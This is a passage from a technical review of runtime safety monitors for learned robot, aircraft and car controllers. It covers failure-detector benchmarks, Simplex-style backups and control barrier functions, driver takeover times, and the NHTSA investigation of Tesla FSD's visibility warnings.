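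To check that the planned actions mattered, the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. Predicting 20 or 30 steps ahead worked slightly worse than predicting ten.

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other detectors in four simulated settings, each with a different robot model, and ran all the detectors themselves. Each cell of the table gives two percentages, balanced accuracy followed by time-weighted accuracy. Time-weighted accuracy replaces the share of failures caught with a score that is higher for earlier alarms. An alarm 30 per cent of the way through a failed run scores 0.7, and a missed failure scores 0.

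| Detector | Trained on failures? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | – | 58 / 49 | 55 / 51 | 51 / 49 |
| Random network distillation | No | 72 / 58 | 87 / 75 | 73 / 67 | 59 / 54 |
| Likelihood score (logpZO) | No | 53 / 48 | 86 / 71 | 78 / 65 | 56 / 55 |
| FIPER | No | 81 / 56 | 87 / 68 | 82 / 65 | 60 / 54 |
| SAFE, adding up scores | Yes | 69 / 62 | 87 / 76 | 67 / 59 | 56 / 55 |
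| SAFE, with memory | Yes | 53 / 50 | 87 / 72 | 60 / 56 | 64 / 58 |
| ReAP | Yes | 77 / 70 | 87 / 78 | 79 / 70 | 78 / 65 |

ReAP has the highest time-weighted accuracy in every setting, but its balanced accuracy is clearly the highest only with Fast-WAM. FIPER, which learns only from successful runs, has higher balanced accuracy than ReAP with OpenVLA and π0.5. With π0, several detectors are practically tied on balanced accuracy.

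The table probably understates SAFE's balanced accuracy, because Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with ReAP's rising labels. When they instead labelled every step of a failed run as failure, the version of SAFE that adds up its scores had a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent with OpenVLA. The rising labels cut this to 69 per cent but raised its time-weighted accuracy from 50 to 62 per cent.

The team also tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, with 40 runs per task. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71, 90 and 80 per cent, the best or equal best on each task. ReAP recorded its alarms without stopping the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

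### Where the method breaks down

The robot models in Liu and colleagues' simulations failed in 20 to 52 per cent of runs, so 300 training runs on LIBERO-10 contained plenty of failures. A controller that rarely fails provides too few to train an error predictor, and the shortage worsens as the controller improves. Having few failures also makes it hard to limit missed failures with conformal prediction.

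The detector may also share the controller's blind spots. If a camera can't show a glass door, a second model that uses the same camera can't detect the door either. It may still learn to recognise the kind of corridor where the controller has hit glass doors before, but it needs recorded collisions to learn from. Daftry and colleagues used a stereo camera to reveal errors that the single camera could not, but only while collecting labels.

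Detectors that use internal features depend even more on the controller, because they can't recover information that the controller has discarded. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that action-related features may miss some perception failures. ReAP partly avoids this by processing the camera images with a separate, general-purpose network. Even so, at one threshold setting, 13 of OpenVLA's 75 failed runs triggered neither of its alarms.

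Retraining the controller can make the detector out of date, because the new controller may fail in different situations. The controller's internal numbers also change, so a detector like SAFE, which uses them, normally has to be retrained too. ReAP doesn't use those numbers, so Liu and colleagues could train it on one robot model and test it on another. Its balanced accuracy on π0 fell from 87 to 82 per cent when it was trained on OpenVLA's runs instead of π0's. The reverse swap lowered its accuracy on OpenVLA from 77 to 68 per cent. Ordinary retraining may reduce accuracy less than switching to a different model. But improving a controller can make its remaining failures harder to predict, as happened with a learned agent for power grids.

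The limit on false alarms no longer strictly holds on new tasks, or after any other change in conditions since calibration. ReAP has no strict guarantee even on familiar tasks. Even if each of its two alarms had a 10 per cent limit, the combined false-alarm rate could reach 20 per cent.

The scores themselves may also work less well on new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained detectors on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the other three with OpenVLA. They even calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of the new tasks, which a developer may not have. ReAP's balanced accuracy was only 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for random network distillation, which was trained without any examples of failure. The results varied by several points between repetitions, so the two-point difference means little.

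These results are much less encouraging than the 83 per cent that Hide-and-Seek achieved on new tasks with the same benchmark and robot model. The better version of SAFE scored 78 per cent on new tasks in one comparison and 65 per cent in the other. The two teams held out different tasks and trained SAFE with different labels, which changed its score by more than the gap between the two best detectors in either comparison.

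### Whether training on failures is worth it

The early results favour training on failures, but the experiments mainly compared it with dropout and a vision program's own confidence, rather than with the stronger novelty scores that came later.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* doesn't settle the question, although its detector beat nearly all the others. The researchers gave their novelty detectors failure data too, using a score for distance from past successes minus a score for distance from past failures. The detectors that compared several sampled actions had no failure data, and their balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 ranged from 49 to 73 per cent. The results do show that how a detector uses failures matters. With OpenVLA on familiar tasks, the version of SAFE with memory scored 67 per cent, while a simple comparison with the most similar past successes and failures scored 76 per cent.

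ReAP's table is a fairer test because the novelty detectors in it learned only from successes. They matched or beat ReAP on balanced accuracy in three of the four settings, but ReAP's alarms there came earlier. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came on average 8 per cent of a run's length before the failure began, as estimated by another AI model, while FIPER's came 49 per cent after. These averages cover only the failures that each detector caught.

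Part of this advantage comes from greater sensitivity. The reported numbers of detected failures imply that ReAP caught 81 per cent of OpenVLA's failures, with a false-alarm rate of 27 per cent, while FIPER caught 68 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. But sensitivity can't explain the results with π0, where ReAP again raised its alarms earlier even though it caught fewer failures than FIPER (78 per cent against 85 per cent) and had a lower false-alarm rate (about 5 per cent against 12 per cent).

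A detector trained on failures can also gain an advantage by learning which tasks usually fail. π0.5's success rates on the simulated tasks ranged from 20 per cent for putting bread in a skillet to 73 per cent for pressing an alarm clock's button. A detector could score well by raising more alarms whenever the skillet appeared, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. A detector trained only on successes can't learn directly which tasks usually fail. This knowledge helps an operator who runs the same tasks every day, but it doesn't carry over to new tasks, which may partly explain why ReAP did so much worse on them.

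Training a detector on failures makes the most sense when the controller still fails often, its tasks will stay the same, and an earlier alarm is worth the effort of collecting failed runs. When failures are rare or tasks change frequently, the evidence gives little reason to prefer this kind of detector to a novelty score. Developers can also run both kinds and respond to an alarm from either, but they must then accept false alarms from both.

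## Monitors that keep a backup controller ready

The detectors described so far estimate whether a learned controller is about to fail. Another kind of monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe if it took over now, and switches to the backup before that is no longer possible. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unproven controller, a simpler backup that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them.

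Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a case from May 2016 in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* in which the unreliable controller was a person. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and his instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

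The system needed no information about why the pilot was flying towards the ground. Runtime assurance can likewise catch a learned controller's confident errors, because the monitor doesn't need to know why the controller is wrong. In the earlier roadworks example, a monitor that measured the distance to the road's real edge would have switched to the backup as the car approached that edge, however closely the five steering networks agreed. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again when they change the main controller. Many of the trained failure detectors, by contrast, go out of date when engineers retrain the controller.

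### The recoverable set

A backup's recoverable set contains every state from which that backup can keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the system is still inside the recoverable set, with some margin. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between checks, so the margin must be at least 2 metres.

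The recoverable set differs from the learned controller's operating envelope. A delivery robot that drives in circles around an empty car park is performing badly, but the monitor does not intervene because the backup could stop the robot at any moment. A skilled controller might fly or drive safely in states from which the backup could not rescue it, but the monitor will still interrupt it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such interruptions become more common if engineers underestimate the recoverable set. Overestimating it is worse, because the monitor may then switch to the backup too late.

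### A braking example

A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where t is the time before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and 5 metres per second squared, the braking itself takes 4 seconds and 40 metres. The rest depends on who brakes.

| Who takes over | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
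|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup | 0.2 s | 4 m | 44 m |
| Person | 3 s | 60 m | 100 m |

The 3-second takeover time is an assumption; the next section covers measured times. If a stopped lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead, the automatic backup can stop the car with 16 metres to spare, but the person can't stop in time. The person could stop within 60 metres only if the car were travelling at 13.7 metres per second or less, while the automatic backup could do so from speeds up to 23.5 metres per second.

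The safe envelope therefore depends on who takes over. If a developer designed a monitor for an automatic backup and later used its signal to alert a driver instead, the alert would come 56 metres too late. A car that relies on its driver has to go more slowly or detect obstacles from further away.

Whether the car can recover also depends on what the backup does. At 35 metres the car can no longer stop, but it might be able to change lanes. Jäger and colleagues use several backups because one may be able to recover from states that another can't.

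### Computing the recoverable set

One formula is enough for the car. For more complicated machines, engineers use reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach from a given starting point, or the states from which it can reach a given goal.

They can do this before the machine enters service and store the result, so the monitor only has to look up the current state. But an exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of measured quantities grows. With 100 values for each, two quantities have 10,000 combinations and eight have 10 million billion. Engineers can instead look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases while the backup is in control. A region bounded by a fixed value of this quantity is recoverable if it lies entirely within the safety limits, though it may be much smaller than the full set of recoverable states.

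The alternative is to simulate the backup from the current state during operation. The current state is recoverable if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as a car standing still or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method handles changes in the surroundings more easily than a stored set, but its predictions may become less accurate further ahead.

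A single simulated run also ignores uncertainty about quantities such as wind or road grip. To account for it, the computer projects a set of possible states forward and encloses them in a simple shape at each step. The shape also includes states the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates. After enough steps, the shape may extend past a safety limit even though no possible state does, and the monitor then switches to the backup controller unnecessarily. More precise shapes reduce this problem but take longer to compute, so the calculation may not finish before the next command is due.

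Jäger and colleagues therefore do the slow calculations in advance for many different conditions, then combine the results that match the current situation. They tested this on a wheeled robot with a driving policy trained by behaviour cloning. The method kept the robot safe, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

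Simulation during operation can also replace the proof that a backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, which lets even a neural network serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, although the controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands.

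### Control barrier functions

A simple switch leaves the learned controller in full command until the last safe moment and then removes it. A control barrier function lets engineers restrict it gradually. The function, usually written h, is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the rule for a safe command is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. This means that h may fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all.

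For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking, ignoring the time before the brakes act. If d is the distance to the obstacle, h = d − v²/10. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/5). The table shows what the rule allows at 20 metres per second with α set to 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
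|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A program called a safety filter checks each command against this rule. If, at 80 metres, the learned controller commands the car to hold its speed, the filter passes the command on. At 60 metres, the filter replaces the same command with the closest permitted one, which is half braking. A larger α would let the car continue for longer and then brake harder.

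The example works because h accounts for the car's maximum braking. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that capping the filter's commands at what the machine can do removes the formal guarantee. A filter that commands more braking than the car can produce can't keep it safe. According to Jäger and colleagues, finding a function that respects such limits is still an open problem for complicated systems. They add that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the controls jerky and wears out the actuators.

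A filter stops intervening once the danger has passed, but in the original Simplex architecture, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the neural controller take control again and retrains it during operation to make it safer.

### Tests on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. They flew the tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. An AI system can fly the VISTA, but a human pilot supplied the commands in these tests.

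The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The system repeatedly simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state and found the smallest margin h to any safety limit. It then blended the pilot's commands with the backup's, giving the backup a share of e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. The backup's share is close to zero when the margin is large and reaches 100 per cent when the margin is zero. Blending needs less computing than searching for the safe command closest to the pilot's, but it can leave a pilot unsure who is controlling the aircraft.

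The team flew 14 tests over five flights, and the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot always kept partial control. In another, the pilot flew towards a virtual boundary, and the system turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary. Further tests combined several limits.

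Singletary and colleagues report success in every test, but the aircraft slightly exceeded some limits. The force on the pilot went above the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the system capped only the command and the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the backup's share of control rose and fell. The system also began to intervene relatively far above the floor.

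Flights in which a pilot tries to break the limits are a demanding test of a monitor meant to work with any controller. But a neural network may fail in ways a pilot wouldn't, such as by reversing its commands many times a second, so these flights don't fully replace tests with a learned controller.

### Safe stops for humanoid robots

Cutting the power is the usual way to stop a robot arm in an emergency, but a walking robot would fall over if it lost power, so it needs a backup controller to bring it to a stable stance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict when such a stop would succeed.

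They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They then copied moments from the recordings into a simulator, started the emergency stop from each one, and noted whether the robot reached a standing pose without falling or colliding. The backup controller had no information about the surroundings, so in most failed stops the robot's upper body hit something while its feet stayed in place. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

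On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. It would therefore have interrupted the robot in 30 per cent of the states where an emergency stop was still possible. In simulation, with a more cautious threshold, it detected 99.4 per cent of unsafe states but correctly classified only 62 per cent of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade for safety functions. But a safety function includes the switch and the stop as well as the monitor, and the team has not yet connected the monitor to a switch.

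The monitor also caught fewer unsafe states, 74.7 per cent instead of 88.8, when the researchers raised the simulated floor friction beyond its usual range. With more grip, the robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it stopped, so it tended to tip over.

### Recovering a humanoid's balance

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a similar monitor for a G1 that is losing its balance. The backup is a balancing policy, and a state counts as recoverable if this policy can bring the robot to a stationary upright pose within 3 seconds.

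Ordinary walking provides few examples of states near the edge of the recoverable set, so the researchers trained a second policy to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that might still be recoverable, then ran the balancing policy from each one. They repeated this for 30 rounds. They also used random network distillation, the novelty score described earlier, to make the monitor treat very unfamiliar states as unrecoverable.

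In 4,096 simulated runs at each of several levels of pushing, the monitor predicted every fall in advance. The strongest pushes lasted up to 0.3 seconds, and on average the torso hit the ground 0.58 seconds after the monitor became highly confident of a fall. Once the monitor was that confident, the balancing policy would probably fail too, so this lead time is useful mainly for reducing damage, for example by bracing for impact. The monitor switched to the balancing policy at a lower level of risk.

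| Walking policy and pushes | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Runs with a switch to the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, strongest pushes | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded, no pushes | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, strongest pushes | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor predicted every fall, but most of the healthy policy's falls still happened because the backup often failed too. Without the monitor, only 12.2 per cent of the healthy policy's runs ended in a fall, so many of the switches to the backup were probably unnecessary. The monitor helped the degraded policy much more. That policy had very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out, and the backup had to take over in nearly every run.

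Feng and colleagues tried the monitor on a real G1 but did not report failure rates. They expect a real robot to fall less often than the simulated ones, because the simulations varied friction, body weight and other properties widely. They acknowledge that the monitor's predictions are not calibrated, so a given score has no guaranteed error rate.

### Monitors for the operational design domain

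Some monitors check whether the system is still in the conditions its developer declared it fit for. A car's monitor might compare the car's position, its speed, the rainfall and the state of the sensors with the declared limits, and request a handover when any of these is about to go outside its limits.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) show how such checks work alongside runtime assurance. They analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The test would take place only in daylight and clear weather, within a set altitude range, and with no other traffic nearby except a photography aircraft. If any other traffic came close, a safety pilot on board would take over until it had gone.

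A safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A separate monitor would switch off both the network and the filter if the aircraft went outside a restricted flight envelope. This envelope is narrower than the range in which the aircraft can fly safely, so the pilot would have some room to recover.

This kind of monitor is easy to explain to operators because its limits are written down, like those in Garmin's manual. It can also warn them well before a predictable limit, though not before a sudden sensor fault. If a map shows that the declared area ends in 2 kilometres, a car at 20 metres per second has 100 seconds to hand over control.

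But the check covers only the parameters the developer listed, so it can miss a change like the interception drone's faster position updates. A backup may also be unable to recover even inside the domain, for example when a car on a dry, mapped road in daylight is too close to a stopped lorry. Conversely, light rain may take a car outside its domain while it can still stop easily. Developers therefore need both checks, one for conditions and one for recovery.

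### Dependence on the model, sensors and backup

The safety guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine, called the plant model, and no longer holds if the real machine behaves very differently. Suppose the monitor in the braking example is designed for a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and switches to the automatic backup 44 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 2.5, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. A monitor always set for a wet road would avoid this, but it would have to switch 84 metres from the obstacle and would interrupt the controller more often on dry days. Learned monitors like those for the humanoids similarly depend on the accuracy of a simulator.

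The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. If the sensors overstate the distance by 10 metres on a dry road, the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. If they miss the obstacle, the monitor won't switch to the backup controller. Like a trained failure detector, a monitor that relies on the controller's own object detector shares its blind spots. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception and notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor makes shared failures less likely.

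The backup has to work when the monitor switches to it. A fault in the brakes, motors or power supply can disable the backup along with the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues say in their tutorial on runtime assurance that the technique is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A poor controller relies on the backup more often, and each switch is another chance for the backup to fail.

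### Safety without completing the task

Zheng and colleagues point out that the backup doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. This makes the backup easier to verify, but the task may remain unfinished, as when a delivery robot stops safely before delivering its parcel.

The learned controller can also fail at its task without causing physical danger. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car with a faulty route planner that could skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. In 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44 per cent of the time without a monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety left this figure unchanged and detected none of the mission faults.

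A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73 per cent. The researchers had to specify the mission's checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel budget in advance. Success is harder to define for a robot that tidies a kitchen.

If the backup can't finish the task, a person may still have to take over. The backup can give that person more time if the system can wait safely. A delivery robot can wait at the side of a pavement for several minutes, but an aeroplane flying in circles has limited fuel, and a car stopped in a motorway lane could be hit from behind.

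## How early a warning must come for a person to take over

The braking example in the previous section allowed a person 3 seconds to take over. That is close to the overall average that researchers have measured for drivers, mostly in driving simulators. But a developer can't decide how early a warning must come from the average alone, because some drivers take several times as long, and a driver who has just touched the brake or steering wheel may still be far from controlling the car well.

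### From the alarm to steady control

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone while a level 3 car drives along a motorway. The car sounds an alarm because a lorry has stopped ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, understand what is wrong, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. The driver then has to put down the phone, move both hands and feet to the controls, and act. After that, the driver still has to bring the car to a suitable speed and hold it steady in its lane.

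These steps overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road. Researchers therefore time several moments separately, such as when the driver looks at the road and when the driver's hands touch the wheel. They most often report the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the time from the alarm, or from the event that requires a response, until the driver intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a button.

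Other researchers use the term differently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that some studies measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel, while others measure until the first deliberate input, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the later moment. A driver can grab the wheel without knowing why the alarm sounded, and the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one situation to another, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex.

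Drivers make deliberate inputs well before they regain good control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulated car either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane. Their steering settled better when the automation switched off at regular intervals and they could expect it. Half a minute of unsteady steering may do no harm on a wide, empty road, but it could cause a crash in a narrow lane through roadworks.

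### Takeover times in 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In all the studies, the drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals before they took over. Only five studies used a real car.

The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range reflects differences in what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, the car counted down 60 seconds to the handover, and participants took over after an average of 19.8 seconds.

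Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways to find out what makes drivers take over faster or slower. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment that differed in only one factor, so that factor probably caused any difference in takeover time. Second, they looked for correlations across all the experiments. This let them study more conditions at once, but the correlations can mislead because experiments with more automation also tended to give drivers more time to respond. Third, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison.

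The table gives average differences from the comparisons within experiments. Car researchers usually call the lead time of a takeover request its "time budget".

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lead time | +1.35 s | No |
| Driver holds a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | No |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Yes |
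| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Driver does a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | No |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Car gives a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | No |
| Driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s | No |
| Request uses sound or vibration, not just a display | −1.41 s | Yes |

In all three analyses, drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and later when they were holding a device or looking at something else. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

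Participants took over about a second faster the second time in the same experiment, so experiments may overstate how quickly drivers take over in ordinary use. A driver who hasn't had to take over in months is probably more like a participant facing the first request, except that the participant knows a request is likely within the next half hour.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers take over sooner when they have less time, so shorter takeover times alone don't show that late warnings work better. Zhang and colleagues cite Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which gives average takeover times for the four most common lead times. The last column of the table shows the difference between the lead time and the average takeover time.

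| Lead time | Average takeover time | Time left after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

With 7 seconds of warning, drivers took nearly three times as long to respond as with 3 seconds, but still had twice as much time left to brake or steer. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with very little time tend to overreact and control the car poorly, while earlier warnings lead to steadier takeovers and fewer accidents.

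The benefit of an earlier warning eventually levels off. Liang and colleagues report that a very early request to take over may seem like a false alarm, which is dangerous if the driver ignores it. A warning several minutes before a known limit might therefore work better as an announcement, with a separate request closer to the limit.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over on a motorway when they were ready, with nothing urgent happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading. Many could presumably have acted sooner in an emergency. Takeover times therefore reflect how quickly drivers want to respond as well as how quickly they can. Zhang and colleagues say this distinction needs more research.

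### Slow drivers and the average

Takeover times are skewed. Most drivers take about the average time, but a few take much longer, and nobody can be faster than average by the same amount. A warning timed for the average driver comes too late for a substantial share of drivers. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Holding a phone delays takeover by 1.33 seconds on average, and it probably delays the slowest drivers by more.

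In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, about 42 per cent of them would need longer than the average, about 8 per cent more than 7 seconds, and about 1 per cent more than 10.3 seconds. Two earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues reached similar figures by other methods. One considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate in general.

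The warning has to come earlier still, because the driver also needs time to avoid the obstacle after taking over. Dividing the stopping distance from the earlier braking example by the car's speed v gives the minimum lead time,

t + v/(2a),

where t is the takeover time and a is the deceleration. At the example's 20 metres per second on a dry road, braking adds 2 seconds to the takeover time.

| Driver | Takeover time | Lead time needed |
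|---|---|---|
| Average in road tests by four manufacturers | 1.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Average in the 129 studies | 2.7 s | 4.7 s |
| Average older driver who was reading | 4.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Same group, exceeded by 1 in 20 (calculated) | 7.8 s | 9.8 s |
| Same group, exceeded by 1 in 100 (calculated) | 10.3 s | 12.3 s |

These lead times are minimums, because they are enough only if the driver brakes as hard as possible from the first touch of the pedal. On a wet road that allows only half the deceleration, each would be 2 seconds longer.

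The road-test average comes from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in these cars were probably test drivers who were watching for trouble, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a customer who has been watching a film would take over. Liang and colleagues warn that times from real cars and simulators can differ substantially, which makes it risky to apply either to all drivers.

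Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the lead time to the driver and situation. The car would predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. This could work for limits that can be identified well in advance, such as the end of a mapped area. But a monitor can't warn of a problem before detecting it. If the car detects a fog bank only 5 seconds ahead, a driver predicted to need 10 seconds will still get at most 5. The car would have to slow down beforehand, or require the driver to watch the road whenever a sudden limit is possible.

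### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When such a system can't continue, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop in a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request begins before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe fault. It then slows down with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

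If an operating limit is known in advance, the system must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before the limit without the driver's help. The original regulation allowed up to 60 kilometres per hour, and a later amendment raised the maximum to 130. At 130, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, so the request must come at least 524 metres before the limit. At 60, about 200 metres is enough. A map can easily locate a motorway exit from either distance.

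Ten seconds would be enough for nearly all the drivers in the urgent takeover experiments to make a first input, but the drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car. The automatic stop protects a driver who never responds, but not one who takes over after 4 seconds and then steers badly, because the automation stops driving once the driver takes over.

A driver gets those 10 seconds only if the system detects its limit in time. If an obstacle is too close for a handover, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

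### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. FSD relies only on cameras, and glare, fog and airborne dust can degrade their images. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor called the degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether this monitor warns drivers early enough.

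NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged had struck and killed a pedestrian, and three other incidents had involved Model 3 cars. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

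NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, lists nine crashes, including the fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the monitor didn't detect the problem or didn't give the driver enough time to react. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

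Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one, and in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

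A companion NHTSA document, which closed the first stage of the case, mentions another possible remedy. In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this works as Tesla says, it would extend the range of conditions FSD can handle, whereas a better monitor would only tell the driver where that range ends. It would not necessarily help in fog or dust, which can hide the road.

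NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took control an average of 1.41 seconds sooner when the warning used sound or vibration than when it was only visual. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 28 metres in that time. The effect of removing Tesla's chime could be smaller or larger, because only a few studies made this comparison and FSD's drivers are supposed to be watching the road already.

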